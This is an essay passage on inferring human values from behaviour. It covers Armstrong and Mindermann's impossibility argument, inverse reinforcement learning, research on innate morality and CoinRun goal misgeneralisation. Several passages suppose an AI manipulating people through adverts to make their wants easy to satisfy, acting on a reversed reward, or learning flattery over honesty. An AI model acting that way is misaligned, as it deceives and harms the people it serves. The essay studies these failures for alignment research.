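2. Anyone who has the behaviour can produce a degenerate pair with a few more lines of code. For example, the indifferent pair needs only the behaviour, a reward of zero and an instruction to ignore the reward.
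3. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest pairs that fit.

Suppose the shortest program for a person's behaviour is a million bits long and a degenerate pair adds 100 bits. A sensible pair, one that matches human judgements about what she wants and where she goes wrong, might add 1,000 bits because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes. A common simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so it would make the sensible pair 2⁹⁰⁰ times less likely than the degenerate one.

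It is less certain that a sensible pair needs those extra bits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does, using an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A program that predicts behaviour has to include this effect, but one that also identifies what people want has to add that paying more because of an irrelevant number is a mistake, while paying more for tastier chocolate is not. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that philosophers and economists have long looked without success for a simple way to infer such judgements from behaviour.

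These arguments don't rule out that a sensible pair is the shortest way to produce the behaviour. If people's behaviour does come from pursuing goals imperfectly, the shortest program for it might contain those goals. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because each would have to contain that program and add something to it. Physics seems to work like this. A law that lists every event could "explain" history, but a few equations and a starting point are presumably much shorter. Nobody knows whether human minds divide as neatly into goals and planning.

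Even if they do, simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its exact opposite. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with a reward what p would do with its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

If a pair fits the behaviour, its reversal does too, because the two minus signs cancel out. In the reversed account of the weak-willed woman, cake is worth +0.6 to her. She eats it because it looks bad at the time, and she says she regrets eating it because she does not regret it. This account sounds absurd, but it is about as simple as the original, since a program that finds the smallest number is about as short as one that finds the largest. An assistant that acted on the reversed reward would do her as much harm as it could.

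Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow a pair that models the person as indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the other half.

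### How much of this is proved

Armstrong and Mindermann fully prove Theorem 1, the bound on losses, and that the degenerate pairs are compatible. Their results about simplicity are only semi-formal because they depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols to write. The length of the shortest program for a given pair differs between any two languages by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large.

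Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit these results to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as putting a minus sign in front of a reward add at most c bits. For these languages, they prove that the degenerate pairs are at most c bits more complex than the simplest pair, and that a pair and its reversal differ in complexity by at most c bits. They leave how small c should be to intuition, and they only conjecture that sensible pairs are much more complex than degenerate ones.

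The specially designed language doesn't rescue the appeal to simplicity, because its designer had to know which pair was sensible before giving it the shortest name. That choice builds in a normative assumption, one about what counts as a person's real preference and what counts as a mistake.

### What an assumed planner makes possible

The usual normative assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is a particular planner, meaning a model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much a system can learn under three standard planners. Two allow for random mistakes. If the planner is correct in these cases, every reward function that fits the behaviour ranks all possible policies in the same order, so the remaining ambiguity does no harm. The third assumes that people always choose the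 best action. It lets the system identify the best policies but usually not the order of the rest.

These guarantees hold only in the environment where the system watched people. Suppose a woman counts a reward one step in the future at 90% of its value. A system learns what she wants but adds a spurious 9 points for entering the kitchen, −1 for each step she stays there and −10 for leaving. If she walks in and leaves at the next step, the extra points come to

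9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.

Longer visits also add up to zero, so the extra points don't affect her choices and her behaviour can't reveal the error. But an assistant that counts the next step at 50% would gain 9 − 0.5 × 10 = 4 points from the same visit, so it would have a reason to keep walking in and out of the kitchen. One that counts it at 99% would lose 0.9 points and have a reason to avoid the kitchen.

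Skalse and Abate prove that the guarantee fails if the assistant weighs the future even slightly differently from the person, or if actions have even slightly different effects in the new environment. Some of the rewards that fit the behaviour can then be as far apart as possible on their scale. A slightly wrong assumption about how the person weighs the future can also lead to a very wrong reward. These are worst cases, and a learner with a sensible prior might rarely meet them. They also found that tiny changes in the observed behaviour can produce large errors, but they point out that their proof of this relies on people who care about almost nothing.

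Competition can limit what a system learns in another way. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) examines a player who responds to an opponent's strategy. A system that sees only one fixed pair of strategies may be unable to recover the player's reward, or even a substitute reward that would reliably lead to similar responses to other strategies.

An assumption much weaker than a complete planner can still be useful. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only an upper limit on how much each person loses through mistakes. Each limit excludes some rewards, and watching more people can exclude others. If the limits are correct and the people's behaviour is varied enough, the system can recover the rewards that make the best behaviour optimal, even if nobody it watched came close to behaving that way.

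The cake-eater example shows how much depends on the limit set on losses from mistakes. If she loses at most 0.8 an evening, she isn't sabotaging herself, because sabotage would mean losing 1. A limit of 0.5 also excludes weak will, which would mean losing 0.6 and may well be the right explanation. No limit excludes habit, because if she acts from habit alone, she wants nothing and can't lose anything. Kim and colleagues have the same difficulty with rewards that are equal for every action, and they need additional rules to exclude them.

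### Words, feelings and brains as evidence

A common reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that people also explain what they want and show how they feel, and an observer can use this evidence along with their actions.

But speech is also behaviour, so the policy already includes what the woman says. All four explanations of her behaviour account for what she says in the morning. To learn from her words, an assistant needs an assumption about when to believe her. It can't believe every expression of regret, since people sometimes express regret out of politeness, as guests do when they leave a dull party.

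In the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, a reader suggested asking people how they want their lives to go, and then learning their values only from lives of that kind. Shah replied that this plan relies on its own theory of mistakes, in which people may be wrong in anything they do except when they talk about how they want their lives to go. The reader agreed that people are probably wrong about that too. Shah thought the plan might still come close enough to people's values to produce a great future, depending on how wrong people are.

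Feelings can reveal what someone values when their choices are misleading. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which children see a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and receive the treats from whichever tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats, although they understand the rule. An observer who looked only at their choices would conclude that they want fewer treats, but their disappointment would presumably show otherwise.

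Sotala proposes that values are concepts people associate with good or bad feelings because of past rewards. But wanting and liking involve different brain processes, and people can crave things they don't enjoy. Sotala gives priority to liking because it seems closer to what matters, and admits that this is a preliminary conjecture. This normative assumption is sensible, but it doesn't settle the question about cake. The woman may enjoy the cake in the evening and feel bad about it the next morning, and someone still has to decide how much each feeling counts.

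An observer who could look inside a person's head would still need assumptions to work out her values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. Only an unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is playing as if he has them. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Those rewards are exact opposites, but her call fits both. If she were a computer program with a variable accurately labelled "chance of winning", her thought process would show which reward is right. The parts of a brain have no labels, so an observer would have to decide what each one represents.

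### Assumptions that people share

The best reply is to accept the theorem and supply the missing assumptions. People constantly judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and these judgements often agree. Theorem 1 applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. If programmers could identify those assumptions, they could build them into machines.

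People only partly share the assumptions needed to infer values from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also affect what people say about their own values. Programmers who try to build in shared assumptions will therefore sometimes build in their own.

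Some researchers already get good results by building in assumptions of this kind. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) starts with a model of how people's social motives produce their choices, and concludes that "the values behind a choice can be recovered from the choice itself". This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because Theorem 1 doesn't rule out inferring values once researchers assume such a model.

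Developers of language models also make such assumptions when they train on people's preferences between answers. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) identifies three: that preferences represent values adequately, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that fitting a model to preference data is a good way to make it safe. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that developers need a theory of value even to decide what to ask, since there are infinitely many things they could ask people to compare. Asking the woman which cake she prefers will show which flavours she likes, while asking whether she would rather have no cake in the house may show that she wants to stop.

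### Tasks that need less

Many useful systems don't need a full theory of what people value. A map application can assume that most drivers choose reasonable routes, and if that assumption is wrong, someone arrives late. An assistant that only imitates a person can copy her policy without inferring a reward. But if she buys cake, the assistant will keep buying it too, whether or not she buys it out of weakness of will. To do better than she does, it has to know which of her choices are mistakes.

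Rawat and Rust describe research in which economists used the cars that Danes bought and traded under very high taxes to estimate what car buyers want. The economists then predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would reduce pollution, raise more revenue and leave most citizens better off. If Denmark made the change, anyone could check the first two predictions, but the third also requires assuming that what people choose to buy is good for them.

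Wrong assumptions matter more when a system can change the person it is learning from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative adverts, sees them buy the products and concludes that they like the products. If a system gives even a small probability to the idea that people want whatever they have been manipulated into doing, it may gain by manipulating them into acting as if they want something very easy to provide. A shopping assistant that can order only cake or no cake has far less opportunity to manipulate people.

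### How little might be enough

For the woman who eats cake, three assumptions are enough to choose among the four explanations:

- She wants something. This excludes habit.
- She usually acts for her own good as she sees it, not against it. This excludes self-sabotage.
- What she says calmly in the morning is better evidence than what she does with cake in front of her. This excludes the idea that she is simply pleasing herself.

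The assumption that people usually act for their own good is very modest. For the commuter, it meant only that β was positive. Applied to a person's whole life, it also rules out the reversal of any explanation in which she is mostly competent, because the reversed explanation would imply that she usually gets the opposite of what she wants.

The assumption about calm speech requires building in much more because it has exceptions. Someone with an eating disorder may calmly say every morning that she regrets eating dinner, and an assistant that believed her would help her starve. A rule that handled both women correctly would need some account of health and illness, and other cases would presumably require further exceptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions, together with enough data, will suffice, but nobody knows how many assumptions are needed.

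The answer also depends on who has to understand the assumptions. "Believe what people say when they are calm, unless they are ill" is enough for a reader who already knows what calm and illness are. A programmer defining those words from scratch might need millions of lines of code. A language model trained on human text has already learned how people use them, along with many judgements about temptation, excuses and regret. For such a learner, weak will may be one of the simplest explanations available. The normative assumptions would then come mostly from the text, including the ones people disagree about. Developers would still have to make the system act on those judgements rather than just predict them, and choose whose to follow when people disagree.

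## How much of human morality is innate

People may be born with some of their values and some of the assumptions they share about one another's values. Humans are the only learners known to acquire human values, so what newborns start with is the best available evidence of how much built-in content is enough to learn them.

The five positions lead to different expectations about people, though more than one of them could be right.

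| Position | What it predicts about people | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning finds values | Good reasoners behave well even if they lack ordinary feelings | Clever people who understand moral arguments and ignore them |
| Simple rewards and rich experience suffice | Newborns have few social preferences, and later values depend on what a child lives through | Preferences for kindness in babies too young to have learned them |
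| Social drives must be built in | Concern for others appears before anyone teaches it, and some children lack it despite good parents | Children without the drives who become kind because of their upbringing |
| Human language supplies what is missing | Values follow the culture a child grows up in | Moral preferences in babies who understand no words |
| Observation needs added assumptions | People read one another's behaviour in ways that the behaviour alone doesn't dictate | Nothing, since this is a theorem, but evidence could show where the assumptions come from |

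The age at which a trait appears can't alone show whether it is innate. Beards and sexual desire appear in adolescence without being taught. A preference seen at six months may still be learned, because a baby who has been fed, held and comforted every day has had many chances to learn what helpful people are like.

### Infants and puppet shows

Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom began the modern research on this question with *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007). Babies watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill and fail. In some scenes a second shape pushed it up, and in others a third shape pushed it back down. An experimenter then offered the baby the helper and the hinderer. All 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper, and so did 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds. In further tests, infants preferred the helper to a neutral shape and the neutral shape to the hinderer,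 so they seemed both to like helping and to dislike hindering. They had no preference when the shapes pushed an object that did not seem to have a goal.

HealthDay's *Babies Identify and Prefer Helpful People* quotes the researchers as calling this capacity "universal and unlearned". The study is limited evidence for such a broad claim, because it tested only a few dozen babies in Connecticut, all at least six months old. The result is unlikely to be luck, though. All 12 of the younger babies chose the helper, which would happen only once in 4,096 experiments if they had reached at random.

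Something other than the helping might have attracted the infants. Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber bounced up and down at the top of the hill after the helper's push. When they made it bounce after the hinderer's push instead, infants preferred the hinderer. Hamlin replied that Scarf's climber didn't keep its eyes on the top of the hill, so the infants may not have realised that it wanted to get there.

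The ManyBabies collaboration, which repeats infant experiments in many laboratories, then tried a standard version at 37 sites on five continents. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues report that they tested 1,018 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old and obtained usable data from 567. About 49% chose the helper. When the shapes pushed a lifeless object, about 56% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differs reliably from the 50% expected from random reaching.

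*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* concludes that babies' preference for helpers is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later, or doesn't appear in this experiment. If it develops later, babies have more time to learn it, which helps the empiricist. But the laboratories showed films so that every baby would see the same thing, while Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom had used live puppets. Babies may not follow a film as well. The study also had to exclude 44% of the babies, although it is hard to see why that would have hidden a strong preference.

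*Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* combines 181 results from 4,036 children aged up to 32 months, including results from unpublished studies. Overall, about 64% preferred the character who had helped, comforted or shared fairly. If infants with no real preference reached or looked at random, only about 28% would need a real preference to produce that figure, because half of the remaining 72% would pick the same character by chance. The preference was smaller in larger samples, which usually suggests that small studies with weak results went unpublished, though the analysis found no sign of this. The preference also depended on whether babies watched live shows or films. Age made little difference, which slightly favors the nativist view, because children who were gradually learning to like helpers should like them more with age.

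The latest positive result comes from *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026), which used a different show and tested babies at home over video calls. A toy bear dropped its ball, and one rabbit always gave it back while another always ran off with it. Afterwards, 22 of the 24 infants looked longer at the helpful rabbit. The researchers then made one of the rabbits slightly inconsistent, so that it helped four times and hindered once, or the reverse. In this version, only 27 of 48 infants looked longer at the more helpful rabbit, which is close to chance. When the inconsistent action came first, infants showed no preference. So even if infants do prefer helpers, they find it hard to judge anyone who sometimes helps and sometimes hinders, as nearly all people do.

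### Five days old

Newborns have had very little time to learn. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) showed five-day-old babies two looping films side by side. In both, a ball struggled up a slope, but in one a second ball pushed it to the top, and in the other the second ball pushed it to the bottom. Eighteen newborns watched the helping film for about 46 seconds on average and the hindering film for 30, and 14 of the 18 watched the helping film longer. Another 18 saw the same pushing with a lifeless ball on the slope and showed no reliable preference overall. The researchers repeated the helping and hindering films with 18 new babies and got almost the same result, but they lost access to the maternity ward before they could repeat the lifeless version.

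These groups are small, and the comparison is less clean than it looks from the averages. In the first of the two viewings, newborns who saw the lifeless ball watched the downward push for 23 seconds and the other film for 13, though they should have found the two equally interesting.

The preference may also have little to do with helping. The helper moves the way the struggling ball was trying to go, and the hinderer moves the opposite way, so a newborn who enjoys seeing two things move in the same direction would look longer at the helper. The control can't rule this out, because it uses a lifeless ball that doesn't try to go anywhere. In another of the experiments, newborns looked longer at a ball that approached another ball (45 seconds) than at one that moved away (25 seconds), although approaching isn't a moral act. Geraci and colleagues acknowledge that infants' responses could be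 social without being moral.

Still, a liking for company and coordinated movement is a social preference, and it is hard to see how a baby could learn it in five days. Newborns also look longer at faces than at scrambled faces, and they get more upset at another newborn's crying than at a recording of their own. Chicks, or at least female ones, appear to avoid an aggressor more than its victim even if they have never seen anything before. These reactions resemble the rough detectors that Byrnes thinks train the rest of the brain to recognise other people. They give a child a starting point, but a baby who cries when another baby cries isn't trying to comfort it.

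### From liking helpers to helping

*Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers* makes the strongest nativist claim, that infants have an innate "moral core" which stays largely intact for life and limits what experience can later teach. Even a solid preference for helpers would not establish this. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* offers another reading of some of the studies, in which a baby who sees one puppet help another may conclude that the two are close, not that the helper is good. This inference would be useful to babies, who depend on knowing who cares for whom, but it is not a judgment about how anyone ought to behave.

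Toddlers' own behaviour is easier to interpret. According to *When revealed after the fact, selfish intentions undermine prosocial actions in 5-year-olds*, in their second year children in many cultures comfort people and help them reach their goals. By three they protest when someone behaves badly, and they step in as readily for another victim as for themselves. But by then they have had a lot of teaching. *Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system* describes early helping as something child and caregiver build together, and cites evidence that encouragement and praise early in the second year are associated with more helping. Praise could create the wish to help or guide a wish the child already has.

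### What twins can show

Studies of twins seem to offer a more direct way to separate genes from experience. Identical twins share practically all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twin share their surroundings equally, any extra resemblance between identical twins must come from the extra shared genes. That is half the total genetic effect, so researchers double it:

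heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* gives an example with height. If the correlation is 0.95 for identical twins and 0.55 for fraternal twins, heritability is 2 × (0.95 − 0.55) = 0.8, so genetic differences account for 80% of the variation in height among those twins. If people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones, the estimate will be too high.

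Heritability measures how much genetic differences explain the differences between people, so a trait that everyone shares can have none, even if genes cause it. *Heritability: Five Battles* gives the example of how many arms a person has. Genes cause people to grow two arms, but few people have any other number, and accidents explain many of the exceptions.

The same is true of kindness. Suppose everyone on an island has a kindness score of 60 points, adjusted up or down a little for the genes they inherited and for how their parents raised them. Genes add or subtract 2 points, which gives a variance of 4. The variance from upbringing depends on how much the islanders' homes differ.

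| Island | Variance from genes | Variance from upbringing | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes differ a lot (+4 or −4) | 4 | 16 | 4/20 = 20% |
| Homes differ little (+1 or −1) | 4 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| Homes differ a lot, and everyone has the same genes | 0 | 16 | 0/16 = 0% |

Heritability rises from 20% in the first row to 80% in the second, although nobody's genes have changed. The dispute about blank-slate learners is mostly about the 60 shared points, which the heritability calculation leaves out. Those points could come from an innate drive to care or from a lesson that every parent on the island teaches, and a twin study would produce the same result in either case.

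### Miller's quarrel with shard theory

In 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used evidence that human traits are heritable to argue against shard theory, the view that experience builds human values out of crude innate rewards. He cited an analysis of nearly 18,000 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which average heritability was 49% and growing up in the same family usually had a negligible effect. Political, religious and moral values are also moderately heritable. Miller argued that if genes only set up a few rewards before birth, their influence should fade as experience accumulates, but it often grows. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to 80% in adulthood, and the heritability of helpful behaviour increased between the ages of two and seven.

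Quintin Pope answered that he would have guessed about 50% too. But he and Alex Turner had made a claim about how genes influence values, which heritability doesn't show. Turner noted that mathematical skill is heritable, even though humans' distant ancestors had so little use for it that evolution is very unlikely to have hardwired it. Playing basketball is probably heritable as well, largely because height is.

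Byrnes explained the rise with age in a similar way. Suppose a girl's innate rewards would make authoritarian politics appeal to her, but she never hears of any as a child, so she doesn't hold authoritarian views. As an adult she meets more people, reads more widely, and comes across authoritarian arguments that appeal to her. Her genes would then influence her values more at forty than at four, because she had to encounter the ideas before they could appeal to her. He added that innate drives can also change with age, as the sex drive does at puberty.

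Miller also rejected Turner's argument that genes can't locate a learned concept such as death. He said that genes build a spine without first scanning one, so they don't need to scan a brain for its idea of death. Turner agreed that evolution makes people avoid dying, but he wanted to know what genes do during development to bring that about, when a child may not learn what death is for years. This part of the dispute was mostly a misunderstanding, and the two men ended up agreeing on more than they had at first.

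Miller is right that genes help to explain why one person is more generous or more devout than another, and anyone who thinks children get their values entirely from their parents has to explain why siblings who grow up together turn out so different. But his evidence doesn't show that the values are hard-wired, and it is easily compatible with Pope's theory because that theory predicts no particular level of heritability. Small family effects don't mean that upbringing is unimportant either, because twin studies can't measure the effect of something that almost every child in them receives. Most of the twins grew up in ordinary homes within one culture, where nearly all parents talk to their children, comfort them and tell them not to hit people.

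### Removing the equipment or the experience

Two cases of early brain damage suggest that a good upbringing is not always enough for a child to learn moral behaviour. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults with damage to the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead. One had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months, and the other had had a tumour removed at three months. Both had normal intelligence and grew up in stable homes with educated parents, and their siblings turned out normally. Yet they lied, stole and attacked people, showed little guilt, and kept doing so however their parents punished them.

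People who suffer similar damage as adults often behave badly too, but unlike these two, they can usually still say what the right thing to do would be. When the researchers gave the two moral dilemmas, they reasoned like much younger children, thinking mainly about how to avoid punishment, even though they had been taught right from wrong.

The two patients' moral impairment is hard to explain if people find values by reasoning, since both could reason well enough about other things. But it is weaker evidence for an innate moral core than it seems, because the two also couldn't hold a job or plan ahead. They may have lost a general ability to learn from consequences, which a learner with no innate morality would need just as much. Two people are also a very small sample, although Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) later found that eight people with early brain damage were unusually willing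 to approve of harming others for their own benefit.

Children in Romania's state orphanages were the opposite case, with healthy brains but little care. Under the Ceaușescu regime, tens of thousands of infants spent their days in cots, with too few staff to hold them or talk to them. Researchers followed a group adopted by British families after the regime fell in 1989. Those who had spent less than six months in an institution did about as well as children adopted within Britain. Of those who had stayed longer, many still had trouble with attention and relationships as young adults, despite years in good homes, but about a fifth had no significant problems at any age.

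One of the most common problems was that these children were too friendly. They would approach a stranger and happily leave with him. A child with no drive towards people wouldn't do that. They seem to have kept the wish for company but never learned to direct it at particular people, as we would expect if the wish is genetic but children learn whom to direct it at through early care.

A trial in Bucharest gives better evidence of cause, because researchers assigned the children at random. They placed 68 of 136 institutionalised infants and toddlers with trained foster families and left the rest in the usual care. Humphreys and colleagues reported in 2015 that, at about twelve, boys from the foster families were less callous than boys from the other group, but they found no clear benefit in girls. Random assignment gave the two groups much the same mix of genes, so the difference must come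 from experience. Genes for ordinary human drives are evidently not enough without somebody to care for the child. But the orphanages deprived children of food, play and stimulation as well as affection, and the children, unlike Hayy, had each other for company.

### Distinctions that nobody teaches

Another argument for innate morality resembles Noam Chomsky's argument about grammar. Marc Hauser and colleagues presented moral dilemmas to thousands of people online. In one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one. About 85% said this was permissible. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. About 12% said this was permissible, though it would also kill one person and save five.

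John Mikhail, a legal scholar, thinks people apply a rule here without knowing that they have it. The man on the side track dies as a side effect of saving the others, whereas the man on the bridge is the means of saving them. Mikhail and Hauser argue as follows:

1. Quite young children draw distinctions of this kind, for example between harm as a means and harm as a side effect, or between doing something and letting it happen.
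2. Parents don't teach these distinctions, and most adults can't state them. Most people in Hauser's study failed to give an adequate reason for treating the two trolley cases differently.
3. What children do see and hear fits many other rules equally well.
4. So children must bring something to the task that favours the right rules, as they do when they learn to speak.

The third step repeats the problem of the dentist and the secret tattoo, and the conclusion follows if "something" means an inductive bias. Mikhail and Hauser make a stronger claim, that the bias is specifically moral.

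Shaun Nichols, Alisabeth Ayars and colleagues replied in 2016 that ordinary statistical learning can explain how children learn moral rules. Suppose a child is working out a rule about toys on the stairs. The rule could be narrow, so that she mustn't put toys there, or wide, so that she mustn't let toys stay there, whoever left them. Imagine 12 situations that would break the wide rule, four in which she puts a toy there herself and eight in which she walks past someone else's. Her parents scold her three times, always for a toy she put there.

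If the narrow rule is right, every scolding has to be for something she did. If the wide rule is right and scoldings fall on violations at random, each has only a 4/12 = 1/3 chance of being for something she did, and the chance of three in a row is

1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27.

A child who began by thinking the two rules equally likely should now be 27/28, or about 96%, sure of the narrow one, and more than 99% sure after five scoldings. She has learned the difference between doing and allowing without anyone mentioning it, because nobody scolded her about other people's toys.

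Nichols and colleagues found that adults who saw a few violations of an invented rule tended to infer that it covered only what people do, not what they allow to happen. In recordings of parents talking to small children, nearly all the prohibitions concerned things the children did themselves. Ayars and Nichols added in 2017 that a learner who has met many narrow rules can reasonably expect the next one to be narrow, so even the general bias towards rules about actions could come from experience.

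This is a good answer to the claim that children couldn't learn such a distinction. It doesn't show that they do learn it this way, since the adults in the experiments already had a morality. The calculation also depends on the child assuming that her parents scold violations at random, when they may not notice the toys she walks past. And she must already be able to tell doing from allowing, and be considering these two rules rather than irrelevant ones. So she starts with some inductive bias, but it need not be specific to morality. The footbridge is harder to explain this way, because parents seldom have reason to scold a child for using somebody as a means. *The Developmental Roots of Sociomoral Cognition* lists the choice between a moral core and general statistical learning among the unresolved disagreements between the main theories.

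Neither account explains why the child cares about being scolded. She can use statistics to infer which rule her parents have, but a sociopath could make the same inference without caring about the scolding.

### Customs that people share and customs that vary

Locke argued from the diversity of customs that no moral rule is innate, relying on travellers' tales. The evidence is now much better. Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues (2019) searched ethnographers' records of 60 societies for moral opinions about seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting what others already possess. People approved of the behaviour in 961 of 962 cases. The one exception was in Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired a man who stole openly because it showed he was not afraid.

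The agreement that Curry and colleagues found counts against the view that a society could approve of just anything. It weakens Locke's argument less than one might expect, because people can also agree about things they have all learned, such as that fire burns. Any group of people who live together will find out that returning favours works. Curry and colleagues also asked only whether people thought each behaviour good, not what they would give up for it. The Greeks who abandoned newborns would have agreed that parents should look after their children, but they didn't think this duty had begun yet.

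People differ more in how far they extend a principle. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies in the 1990s. The average offer ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru, who mostly deal with their own families, to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, whose hunts depend on sharing both the work and the meat.

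Societies differ even over the importance of intentions, which are central to Mikhail's proposed grammar. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) asked people in ten societies about someone who took another person's bag, either on purpose or by mistake. People in Los Angeles judged the deliberate theft far more harshly than the mistake, while people on the Fijian island of Yasawa judged the two almost equally harshly. The islanders can presumably tell a mistake from a theft, but they give the difference less moral weight, so at least that weight seems to be learned.

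An experiment with children suggests how shared beginnings could lead to different customs. Blake and colleagues (2015) seated pairs of children across from each other in seven countries and let one child accept or refuse a division of sweets. If that child refused, neither got any. In all seven countries, children came to refuse divisions that gave them less than their partner. Only in the United States, Canada and Uganda did older children also refuse divisions that gave them more. Resentment at being worse off therefore develops nearly everywhere, while discomfort at being better off, which is much closer to what most people mean by fairness, depends on where a child grows up.

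### Which parts look innate

The case for innate drives is strongest for simple behaviours. Newborns attend to faces and get upset when others cry, and children who had almost no care in their first years still seek people out. Evolution probably supplies pain, hunger and an interest in other people. It probably also supplies a dislike of getting less than someone else, though this appears late enough that learning can't be ruled out. Simple rewards and punishments, such as sugar and pain, would probably not be enough on their own to produce a human being. But none of these innate reactions is a moral principle, and several could lead to clinging, envy or gang loyalty as easily as to moral behaviour.

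Moral rules that are specific enough to break seem to be learned, and nobody has found one in a baby. Societies differ on how much to offer a stranger, whether an accident excuses a loss, when a parent's duty begins and what belongs to whom, and children move towards their own society's answers as they grow up. Reason may help them apply or question these rules, and language clearly helps pass them on.

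The most important question for this dispute is whether people are born with any leaning towards goodness as such, something between the drives and the rules. A preference for those who help others would be the simplest example, but after almost two decades of experiments it isn't clear that six-month-olds have one. Another possible example is the distinction between harming someone as a means and harming them as a side effect. Researchers also don't yet know whether adult compassion needs its own drive, as Byrnes believes, or grows out of a more general liking for company.

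Researchers can test whether the mind is more like Leibniz's veined marble or Locke's blank paper by checking whether older children learn some moral lessons more easily than others. Animals learn unevenly in this way. A rat that feels sick hours after a meal will avoid the taste, but it is slow to connect a taste with an electric shock. Joshua Rottman and Deborah Kelemen (2012) ran part of this test. They told seven-year-olds about aliens who did odd but harmless things, such as covering their heads with sticks. Children who heard that the acts were disgusting or unnatural readily judged them wrong, so one short session was enough to teach a new prohibition. The experimenters didn't test whether children would resist being taught that the aliens were right to hurt each other, as they should if the mind is like Leibniz's marble.

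## Whether learned values hold in new conditions

A seven-year-old can pick up a new prohibition in one short session, and developers can teach one to a language model with a few thousand examples. It is harder to get either to follow the prohibition in situations the lessons didn't cover, or when they could gain by breaking it. Researchers can test this more directly on AI systems than on children, because they can train several copies of the same system, varying one lesson, and then give every copy the same incentive to break the prohibition.

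When a learned value fails, developers need to know why, because each cause has a different fix. The system may have started without something it needed, such as a drive to care about people, which developers would have to build in. The feedback may have rewarded the wrong behaviour, which developers could correct by checking the system's work more carefully. Or the feedback may have been right but the system generalised badly from it, which developers could correct by varying the situations it learns from.

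### Agents that ran past the coin

The best-known early example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching any obstacle. The only reward is for collecting the coin.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on this game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and then moved the coin to random places that the agents could still reach. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They still jumped and dodged as well as ever, but they used these skills to pursue a goal nobody had intended to teach, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

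The designers gave a reward of 1 for touching the coin. In training, the coin always lay next to the wall at the right-hand end, so a reward of 1 for reaching that end would have been identical on every level. An agent that pursued the coin and an agent that pursued the wall would have earned the same rewards and received the same corrections. A hundred thousand such levels contain no more evidence about which goal is right than one level does. Which goal the agents learned therefore depended on their inductive bias, which favoured running to the end.

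The agents' scores after the coin was moved probably overstate how well they had learned to seek it. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels still collected the moved coin in 59.13% of them. But a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It probably collected most of the coins because they were in its path.

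Varying the coin's position during training fixed the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level. The trained agents then went for the coin wherever it was, even in parts of the level where they had never seen one. If the coin is sometimes a little way from the wall, an agent that only heads for the wall sometimes misses the reward, and training can correct it.

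The reward in CoinRun was correct, so this was a failure of generalisation. It was also unusually easy to fix, because the researchers knew which two goals to separate and could separate them by moving a coin. Honesty is much harder to separate from flattery, because a teacher who doesn't know she is wrong will reward the flattering answer. In that case, more varied lessons won't help unless the feedback also improves.

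### A narrow fault that spreads

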